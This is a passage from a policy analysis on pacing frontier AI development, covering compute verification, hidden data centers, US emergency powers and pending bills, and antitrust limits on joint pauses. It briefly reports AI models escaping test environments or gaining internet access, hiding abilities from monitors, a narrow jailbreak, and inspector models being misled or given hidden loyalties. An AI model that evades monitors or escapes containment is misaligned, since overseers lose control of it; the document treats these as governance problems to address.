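If the verifier re-runs a fraction f of tasks, each forbidden task has a 1 − f chance of not being re-run. The cheating goes unnoticed only if the verifier misses all k forbidden tasks, which has a probability of (1 − f)^k. If the verifier re-runs 0.1% of tasks and 3,000 are forbidden, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%.

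| Share of tasks re-run | 300 forbidden tasks | 3,000 forbidden tasks | 30,000 forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of detection depends on the number of forbidden tasks, not the total number of tasks. The verifier has a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden task when the sample would contain about three on average. The method is therefore good at catching large projects and poor at catching small ones, which suits an agreement about frontier AI.

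A training run might count as one task, so the operator has to record it in pieces. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides fine-tuning and inference into blocks and stores hashes for them. A verifier can then check any block without re-running the earlier ones. If a forbidden training run consisted of 100,000 blocks, re-running 0.003% of all blocks would give a 95% chance of selecting at least one block from that run.

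The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which tasks the verifier will choose, so the verifier must choose them at random after receiving the hashes. It also assumes that re-running a forbidden task always exposes it. If a re-run exposed one only half the time, the 95% in the first example would fall to 78%.

The most demanding assumption is that the declarations are complete, because a task missing from the records cannot be sampled. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The devices would store a hash of everything that passes through, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash. An operator who ran secret work would struggle to get the results out of the building unnoticed. Power meters also help, because the declared tasks have to account for the electricity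 the chips used.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a task is useful only if honest work gives the same result both times, and AI models often give different results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software, produced 80 different outputs. Outputs can differ because chips round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the chip is handling at once.

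Karvonen and colleagues allow for small differences and check whether they are larger than rounding would explain. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, and more than 98% of tokens then match. When the researchers swapped in a compressed version of the model that needs less computing power, their method detected the swap almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no added overhead for the provider. Checking an answer also takes less computing power than generating it, because a verifier can feed the finished answer through the model all at once, which is often three to five times as fast per token.

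However, a dishonest operator could hide something within the differences the verifier tolerates. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that the verifier usually doesn't have to tolerate any. Rounding follows fixed rules, so the verifier can reproduce a result to the last bit if it knows the chip type, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the number of requests changes during normal operation, and recording it adds one number per step. An earlier method, which made results identical regardless of the number of requests, reduced the chips' output by about 20%.

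Cankaya also built a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of a small language model's calculations on four types of Nvidia chip, so a verifier might not need the same hardware as the operator. Exact prediction isn't always possible, because some software for compressed models adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya's experiments also cover only inference, and the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* still allows small numerical differences when a verifier repeats fine-tuning.

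In principle, an operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof instead of records. Such a proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The method is currently far too slow. According to figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues, proving a single 2,000-token answer from a medium-sized model would take about 18 days. IFP wants to offer prizes for faster methods and points to an earlier contest in which the best entry in one category achieved a 150-fold speedup. Even with a speedup of that size, proving each answer would take almost three hours.

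Spot checks can confirm that a record is accurate, but not whether the work was allowed. If a company accurately records an experiment's computation and labels it safety research, a re-run will match the record even if the experiment was meant to make models more capable.

### An AI inspector that forgets

Someone has to judge what the work was for, but a human inspector would remember the confidential records they read. IFP therefore suggests using a trusted AI system. The two sides would first agree on the model and the question, such as whether any of the listed jobs broke the agreement. They would then load the model onto an isolated computer and give it the confidential records of the side being checked. The model would return the shortest possible answer, such as "the agreement was not breached", and the operators would wipe its memory.

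A yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but twenty of them can distinguish among about a million possibilities. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

An AI inspector could in principle help classify computing jobs, as compute shares require, by reading thousands of job descriptions and the code behind them and flagging those that looked like capability research. But IFP doubts that every rule of this kind is enforceable, and warns that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only to improve alignment may be impossible to verify. If the developers themselves can't say whether an experiment serves safety or capabilities, there is no correct answer for an AI inspector to find.

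Both sides would also have to trust the inspector model. The side under inspection could prepare its records to mislead the inspector, and either side might worry that the other had trained a hidden loyalty into it. IFP expects people to keep finding new ways to manipulate the inspector as defenses improve, and proposes checking its answers against other methods. IFP doesn't measure how well an inspector would perform, so this method has much less evidence behind it than meters or spot checks.

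### Data centers that nobody declares

None of these methods works on a building that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare finding hidden facilities with monitoring known ones and tracking new chips. They conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first of the three to become unworkable as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. The parties also have to find a site before they can cut its power, which is their fallback if monitoring leaves doubts.

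Satellites are a good starting point because using them doesn't require the other country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary buildings. The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a government that made a serious effort to conceal even a larger site could make it hard to find.

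A site at that limit would be small by frontier standards but could still be dangerous. In about two months, ten thousand H100s could do as much computation as it took to train GPT-4. The danger also grows as training methods improve. IFP thinks efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If so, in two years the same site could do what takes a million chips today.

Electricity records can narrow the search for data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, points out that countries can share such data more readily than most intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could realistically check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, as well as the factories and other businesses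 that use as much power.

Tracking chip sales could also help find hidden projects. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to its data center, a hidden project couldn't grow, so searching for hidden projects would matter mainly at the start of an agreement. MIRI's draft would also use several years of past sales records, because MIRI argues that even a secret government program probably bought its chips through channels that investigators could trace.

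Estimates of how many existing chips would go untraced differ considerably. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's more optimistic estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million.

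The estimates differ partly because they assume different levels of cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten start from public information, while the AI Futures Project assumes that the United States and China both open their suppliers' customer records. Under either estimate, the missing chips are not necessarily all in one place. Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't show where it is or how it is being used, so even the optimistic estimate depends on further checks.

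A few hundred thousand hidden chips would matter less under pacing than under a long pause. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the case for the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with projects operating openly. That is plausible while those projects keep improving, but if they stopped for several years, a hidden project would have time to catch up.

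IFP wants US intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. The agencies would combine satellite and infrared images with chip-sales data, intercepted communications and human sources. They already track nuclear material in a similar way to support international inspectors. Baker and colleagues also propose interviews and whistleblower protection, which need little new technology. Nobody knows how well these two measures would work, since that depends on how many people know about any secret computing and how loyal they are.

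### From experiments to working equipment

IFP writes that, by some optimistic measures, "barely 50 people" worldwide work on technical verification of AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install simple verification hardware in the data centers and build a separate, jointly checked facility to analyze confidential records.

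The equipment might be cheap compared with the data centers it monitors. Rodriguez and Cox, who advocate using it, estimate an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center. Nobody has yet built the hardware at scale.

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead with industry. Companies, philanthropists and government would agree on what they need to verify and by when, and the consortium would fund technical teams and track their progress. It would also arrange access to hardware, since lack of access is a major obstacle for small research groups. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and IFP estimates that an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. Companies would donate equipment for shared testbeds where researchers could try to break their own designs.

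Some prizes would go to anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as recognizing types of work from meter readings that someone has tried to manipulate. A larger contest would give each team its own small cluster using less than one megawatt. The teams, which might include AI companies and national AI institutes, would sign mock agreements, for instance to run inference but no pretraining. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one.

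That contest addresses a weakness in most of the studies above, which had the same people design both the detector and the disguises. Competing teams with money at stake would try harder. IFP admits that these teams still couldn't match the best efforts of a major power's intelligence services, so it wants those services to test the consortium's next project, a pilot data center. The pilot would show whether all the parts work together on frontier models at a reasonable cost. IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science.

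IFP acknowledges that the US government's involvement might make other governments trust the results less. It would accept that to move faster, though ideally other countries would take part or at least be able to observe the work. The loss of trust could be a serious problem, since a meter that Beijing suspects is being used to spy is of little use in an agreement with China.

The speed of work on verification matters because OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, and technology that takes "a few years" to develop could easily be finished after that. If governments reached an agreement before the technology was ready, IFP expects intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

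## What the US government can already do, and what it has done since the letter

Inside the United States, a slowdown depends more on legal authority than on new equipment. IFP thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to hold American companies to a limit, but the threat only works if a law lets an official set that limit. In June 2026 the government took two leading models off the market within hours. It is much less clear whether the government could also make a company slow its own research.

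### Controls on releases

The July signers wanted to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". They most likely meant the voluntary government review of frontier models before release, which Executive Order 14409 set up on June 2. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office to the White House (2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack. The agencies also decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

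Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Five senators described what followed in an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The senators wrote that the undisclosed security concern behind the order was later described as a narrow jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Commerce let a group of trusted partners back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted all restrictions on June 30.

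*When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act. The act carries criminal penalties, which left Anthropic little choice. The government followed no formal process before using the act.

Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. With Anthropic's models still partly offline, OpenAI had good reason to cooperate.

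On August 4, a week after the letter, officials briefed a handful of companies on the new framework for voluntary reviews and told them the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry worried companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

These measures all concern who may use a finished model, but the letter's signers were worried about what companies do with models before anyone else can use them. Limiting customers' access to GPT-5.6 could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which started inside OpenAI. Holding back a release may also free up chips for research, because a model with fewer users takes less compute to run.

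The June order also had drawbacks that a pacing rule would need to avoid. The senators reported that the share price of a Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline. They feared that customers who could lose an American model without notice would choose a Chinese one. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race. One company's share price is weak evidence of a lasting shift to Chinese models, but supporters of regulation also complained about unpredictability. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he favored clear rules but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

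### Powers that could reach research

Export controls can restrict some activity within a company. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because US law can treat giving a foreign national access to sensitive technology as an export, even if nobody leaves the country. Commerce could use the same power to bar foreign researchers from a new model while their American colleagues kept using it. How much this slowed a company would depend on how many foreigners it employs, which has little to do with how dangerous its research is. The restriction would also work less well as research became more automated, because a few citizens could supervise thousands of AI agents.

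The Defense Production Act of 1950 is another candidate. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act also lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The government could argue that data centers are such facilities, and that a president may therefore order companies to use their chips to serve customers instead of for research. This reading would be new, and the companies would probably challenge it in court.

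Officials can also pressure companies, as they did with GPT-5.6. The five senators asked which laws the administration relied on when it asked a company to change a model, especially if it had mentioned export controls as the alternative. They also asked what standards it would use to restrict development as well as release, and requested an answer within 30 days. A president could similarly ask the leading companies in private to slow down. But an informal request doesn't assure a company that its rivals received the same one, which is the problem the July signers wanted to solve.

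In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argued that the government could act almost immediately, with little preparation, by ordering companies to use all their compute for customers. This is probably practical, since inspectors could check such a crude rule without new technology, but the limits above make it harder legally. An emergency order might hold for a few weeks while judges considered it, and the companies might comply voluntarily if they wanted a slowdown. A lasting rule on compute shares or on the age of the models used for research would almost certainly need an act of Congress, as would a requirement to admit evaluators with the power to report violations.

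### The agency that would do the work

CAISI is the government's main civilian center of expertise on frontier models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models with the companies that make them. It has also published evaluations of Chinese models and reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's.

CAISI's position became less secure in June. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The executive order had just given classified testing of hacking ability to other agencies and let the director of the NSA decide when to share the results. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and keep publishing where possible. There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret, but secrecy is a problem for pacing because companies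 and foreign governments would have to trust measurements they could not see.

IFP wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year, which would support 184 employees. That is about $457,000 per employee, and it would presumably also have to cover computing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has recommended between $50 million and $100 million, so IFP's figure has some support on the right. IFP thinks that managing a response to automated research would take substantially more than $84 million.

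IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. The agency would advise senior officials, place staff inside companies, organize outside evaluators, and advise on export controls for AI products. It could also sign contracts with the companies, for instance to subsidize compute for their alignment teams. None of these powers would let CAISI stop a project, so another official would have to act on its advice.

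A mandatory test can be weak if the tester is short of staff. OpenAI has proposed requiring a CAISI evaluation of every frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. If automated research made releases more frequent, CAISI could examine each one less thoroughly on a fixed budget.

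Congress may not choose CAISI for the job. A bipartisan discussion draft from June included a part on the center, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Lori Trahan's office. The bill that the draft's sponsors introduced in July gives the main duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

### What each bill would let an official stop

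For pacing, the main difference between the bills in Congress is whether they cover research as well as release. The comparison below uses the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), IFP's account of the AI Incident Reporting Act, and the announcement from Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). It also uses The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) for Anthropic's draft bill, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, for the newest House plan.

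| Proposal | What an official could stop | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June) | Nothing; companies would have to file reports | A model shows without prompting that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, among other triggers |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A company's development, release or internal use of a model | An imminent risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
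| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | A model's operation, through emergency orders from Homeland Security | A system that could cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | The launch of a model | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | "Dangerous models", through a targeted emergency power | A serious and immediate danger |

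The FRONTIER Act goes furthest inside the companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it days before the July letter, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Commerce decides provisionally that a company's work on a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
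2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. If the Secretary then makes a full written finding, a final order can follow. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

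An order could forbid only particular uses of a model. For example, the Secretary could bar a company from using its newest model for AI research while customers continued to use it. An order could also apply only until specified safeguards were in place, which resembles the conditional limits that OpenAI's leaders want. By default, it would cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, so a company could not pass the model's abilities on to a successor that way.

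The bill is still a poor tool for slowing a whole industry. Each order has to name a developer and describe the conduct that creates the danger. To stop one company's project for a year, the Secretary would have to make at least four written findings, one for the final order and three for renewals. Stopping similar projects at three companies would take at least twelve. The Secretary would also have to show an imminent risk each time, and rapid progress alone would not count. A year of faster research might leave regulators far behind without any single project posing an imminent risk of killing 50 people.

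A little-noticed clause could make pacing harder by making the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model's development or use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent another sudden export order like June's if the government justified it by such a risk. The clause seems to allow restrictions based on slower or less certain dangers, but a president would need authority under another law to impose them. Congress could also write an exception into a later pacing law.

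Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year. A company that expected to gain a decisive lead might be willing to pay that. The threat of up to ten years in prison for willful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to addressing the signers' concern, because a model's ability to automate AI research is itself a reason to file a report, even if the company never releases the model. But even if Congress passed both bills, officials might learn that a company had automated its research and have no power to order the company to slow down until a much more specific danger appeared. To support pacing, a law would have to make automated research a ground for such an order.

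Anthropic briefly seemed to favor such a connection. Amodei introduced its June framework with a call for legal authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". Quartz (2026) reported that the framework named AI-accelerated AI development as one of four types of catastrophic risk. The Brussels Times lists only three grounds for blocking a launch in the October draft: biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order comes before the court case. That difference could matter a great deal if AI were improving substantially within weeks.

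The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, it covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of compute. Defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. Companies would also have to report incidents such as loss of control or a model hiding an ability from monitors, which makes the bill's reporting rules well suited to the events of July. But a threshold based on a model's revenue could miss a research prototype that the company never sells.

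Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the SAFE AI Act outline on November 19, while still asking experts for advice on the bill's text. Maloy spoke of checking systems "before those systems go into wide use", which suggests a focus on release. Jacobs pointed to models breaking out of test environments, which a law covering only release would not prevent. The three representatives will have to decide in the final text whether the emergency power covers training.

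### How the president and Congress responded

The administration has intervened more than its public statements suggest. On September 14, after Amodei and others had called for a slowdown, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He had also called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His post added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His officials had used some of that power three months earlier. He appears to object to standing rules more than to intervention, so the companies cannot predict what he would do in a crisis.

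Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters the next day that the companies could regulate themselves. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, but he ruled out a moratorium, saying the United States would lose its edge to China. His response does not address the problem raised in the July letter, whose signers asked for help because competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own.

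Senate Republicans were divided. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, but he was unsure whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to draw up the first rules. That same week, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft being negotiated in the Senate that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

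On September 29 Trump and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with AI executives, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Afterwards Trump and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The commitment makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that when reporters asked Trump why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Since each company answers only for itself, the commitment does little to reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

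On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a bill without a formal vote, which any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for independent judges. Even this bill focused on release, so its failure was a smaller setback for the signers than Cruz's reasons for objecting. A senator who thinks the bill would give the Commerce Department too much authority over releases is unlikely to want the department to control research as well.

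Some Republicans want the government to do more. Josh Hawley called for mandatory testing of AI models before release, citing national security. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would make the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control.

The November elections changed the outlook somewhat. Members of the incoming Congress have shown an appetite for stricter regulation, according to *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, which favors light regulation. But any bill would have to survive a veto by Trump, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Like any pending bill, the FRONTIER Act will also lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

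Semafor considered the bill from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar the only one with a chance of passing in the remaining weeks of the old Congress. Cruz has described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which is very different from automated AI research. The talks later stalled over disagreements with Anthropic. The financial news service Newsquawk, citing a Punchbowl report, wrote that the company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, or court orders to stop an activity.

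### Who would write the rules

That episode supports a common objection to pacing, which is that the largest AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Economists call this regulatory capture. OpenAI helped word the July letter, Anthropic has written its own bill, and the chief executives negotiated their commitments over lunch with the president. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would also protect those companies from new competitors.

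The secret review framework shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Officials told some companies what the government wanted, and others had to guess. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the White House was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Trahan makes a similar argument for her bill, which she says would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public can see it.

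The FRONTIER Act also raises suspicion because it would stop states from adding their own requirements on disclosure, auditing and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Many in the industry want a single federal standard. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the similar provision in the June draft a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If Congress overrode state rules but passed only weak ones of its own, the companies would face less oversight than before. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this by letting states go further than the federal government.

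Supporters of regulation reply that the companies already write the rules. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether anyone trusts companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" to put safety ahead of their share price. On this view, leaving out the government would remove the only party with the authority to overrule the companies, and so would not reduce the industry's influence.

The size thresholds also address part of the objection. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous assessment by an outside organization only if a company has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Start-ups would be exempt, so the heaviest costs would fall on the companies accused of regulatory capture. However, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training gets cheaper, a small company might build a dangerous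 model without meeting them.

The choice of assessors is a more serious weakness. The largest developers would hire their own from among those the government licenses. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes several protections, including annual reports to Congress on whether the assessors are independent of the industry. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but an assessor known for such findings might struggle to get hired. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's draft would not require assessors to be licensed at all.

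Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to do the first assessments itself, because no private market for them exists yet. Approved private firms could gradually take over, but the government would always keep the power to act if they failed. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government-run system could be faster as well as more independent. Both ideas depend on CAISI or a similar agency having enough expert staff.

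Capture therefore depends partly on how a law is designed, and the reported dispute over injunctions suggests that enforcement powers are the part to examine. If Punchbowl's sources are right, Anthropic accepted disclosure requirements, which reduce a company's privacy, but resisted a strong form of injunction, which can stop its work. There are good-faith reasons to resist, as the company had just seen how abruptly the Commerce Department could use its power. But a pacing law written around that preference would give the government a lot of information about automated research and no power to slow it.

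## Coordination between rival companies and antitrust law

Without a federal law to set the pace of AI development, the leading AI companies could try to agree on a pace themselves. However, antitrust law may forbid such an agreement, and each company has a commercial reason to break it.

### A game between two companies

Economists call the commercial problem a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Both would get shorter sentences if neither confessed than if both did, but each can shorten their own by confessing, whatever the other does.

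Suppose that two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one company, counting both its profits and the danger of a catastrophe:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 6 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 8 | 3 |

If its rival slows down, a company scores 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down, because racing gives it the lead. If its rival races, it scores 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down, because racing lets it keep up. Racing scores higher in both cases, even if the companies have promised to slow down, because a promise doesn't change the scores. Both companies therefore race and score 3 each, although they would have scored 6 each by slowing down together.

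A penalty for racing does. Racing gains a company two points whatever its rival does, so slowing down becomes the better choice if

chance of getting caught × penalty > 2

If inspectors catch 90% of violations, a penalty of 2.3 points is enough. If they catch half, it has to be more than 4, and if they catch only 10%, more than 20. A company can't pay more than it has, so at some point bigger fines can't make up for poor verification.

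The companies could also punish each other. Suppose they play repeatedly, and if either one races, both race in every later round. A cheater would then score 8 once and 3 from then on, instead of 6 every time. Cheating gains nothing on average if the chance of another round is always at least 40%. But each company has to be able to see what the other did, and the threat is useless if one round of racing could win the contest for good, which a company that expects runaway self-improvement may believe.

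Some companies might prefer to slow down if their rivals do. Suppose a company takes the danger more seriously, so that a lead it won by racing is worth only 5. Slowing down is now the best response to a rival that slows down, but racing is still the best response to one that races. The choice depends on p, the chance that the rival slows down:

average score from slowing down = 6p + 1(1 − p)

average score from racing = 5p + 3(1 − p)

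Slowing down has the better average outcome for a company only if p, the chance that its rivals also slow down, is more than two-thirds. These companies would slow down without the threat of a penalty if they had enough confidence in each other, but the confidence required is high. If a company has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is about 66%, which is slightly too low if a single racer can spoil the agreement.

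Verification can provide that confidence, and it also reduces the harm from misplaced trust. If a company could detect cheating early and resume racing before it fell far behind, slowing down alone might score 2.5 instead of 1. The company would then need to be only one-third sure that its rival would slow down too.

Anthropic says it has this kind of preference. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its June statement that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But a company that planned to cheat would also have good reason to say this, since it would gain most if its rivals slowed down and it didn't. A company's lobbying may be better evidence of what it prefers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken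 or defeat mandatory audits in several states.

### Stopping alone

According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), one of the first criticisms of the July letter was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Senator Sanders's August letter to three chief executives also assumed that the companies could act on their own. In it, Sanders challenged them to keep their past promises to slow down or stop under certain conditions, but included no bill or regulatory demand, according to State of AI's *Bernie Sanders Orders Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to Halt AI Development* (2026).

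The objection is right about dangers inside a single company. A developer that can't contain its models can make an escape less likely by stopping its own training, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI has done this twice. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) linked that pause to the Hugging Face break-in. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

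Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which is a commercial cost. It still released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These pauses did little to slow the race. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, 11 days amount to about 0.4 points, far less than the margin of error for a single model. About two weeks after announcing the first pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios said was heralded as a "generational leap". The second escape also suggests that two weeks were not enough to fix the company's containment problems. A short pause can give engineers time to repair a known fault, but it is weak evidence that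 a company would stop for months while its rivals continued.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics organized by the Center for AI Safety later faulted it for doing so. The June statement replaced those commitments with a conditional offer. Felstead quotes the company's view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation the company wants.

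This is a reasonable position in the game above, where a company that slows down alone scores 1 while the other still races. But a company that makes a conditional offer gives up nothing until someone else accepts it, so the change made Anthropic's promise more realistic and easier to keep. Companies have also waited for each other before. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but Felstead notes that no company paused.

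### Why an agreement could be illegal

If stopping alone achieves too little, companies could stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so companies can't defend such an agreement by explaining why they made it. Price fixing is the best-known example, and agreements to limit output are usually treated the same way.

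In a joint pause, competitors agree not to develop or sell better products, which closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Felstead therefore considers a joint pause the form of safety cooperation most likely to break the law. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so it runs little risk under Section 1.

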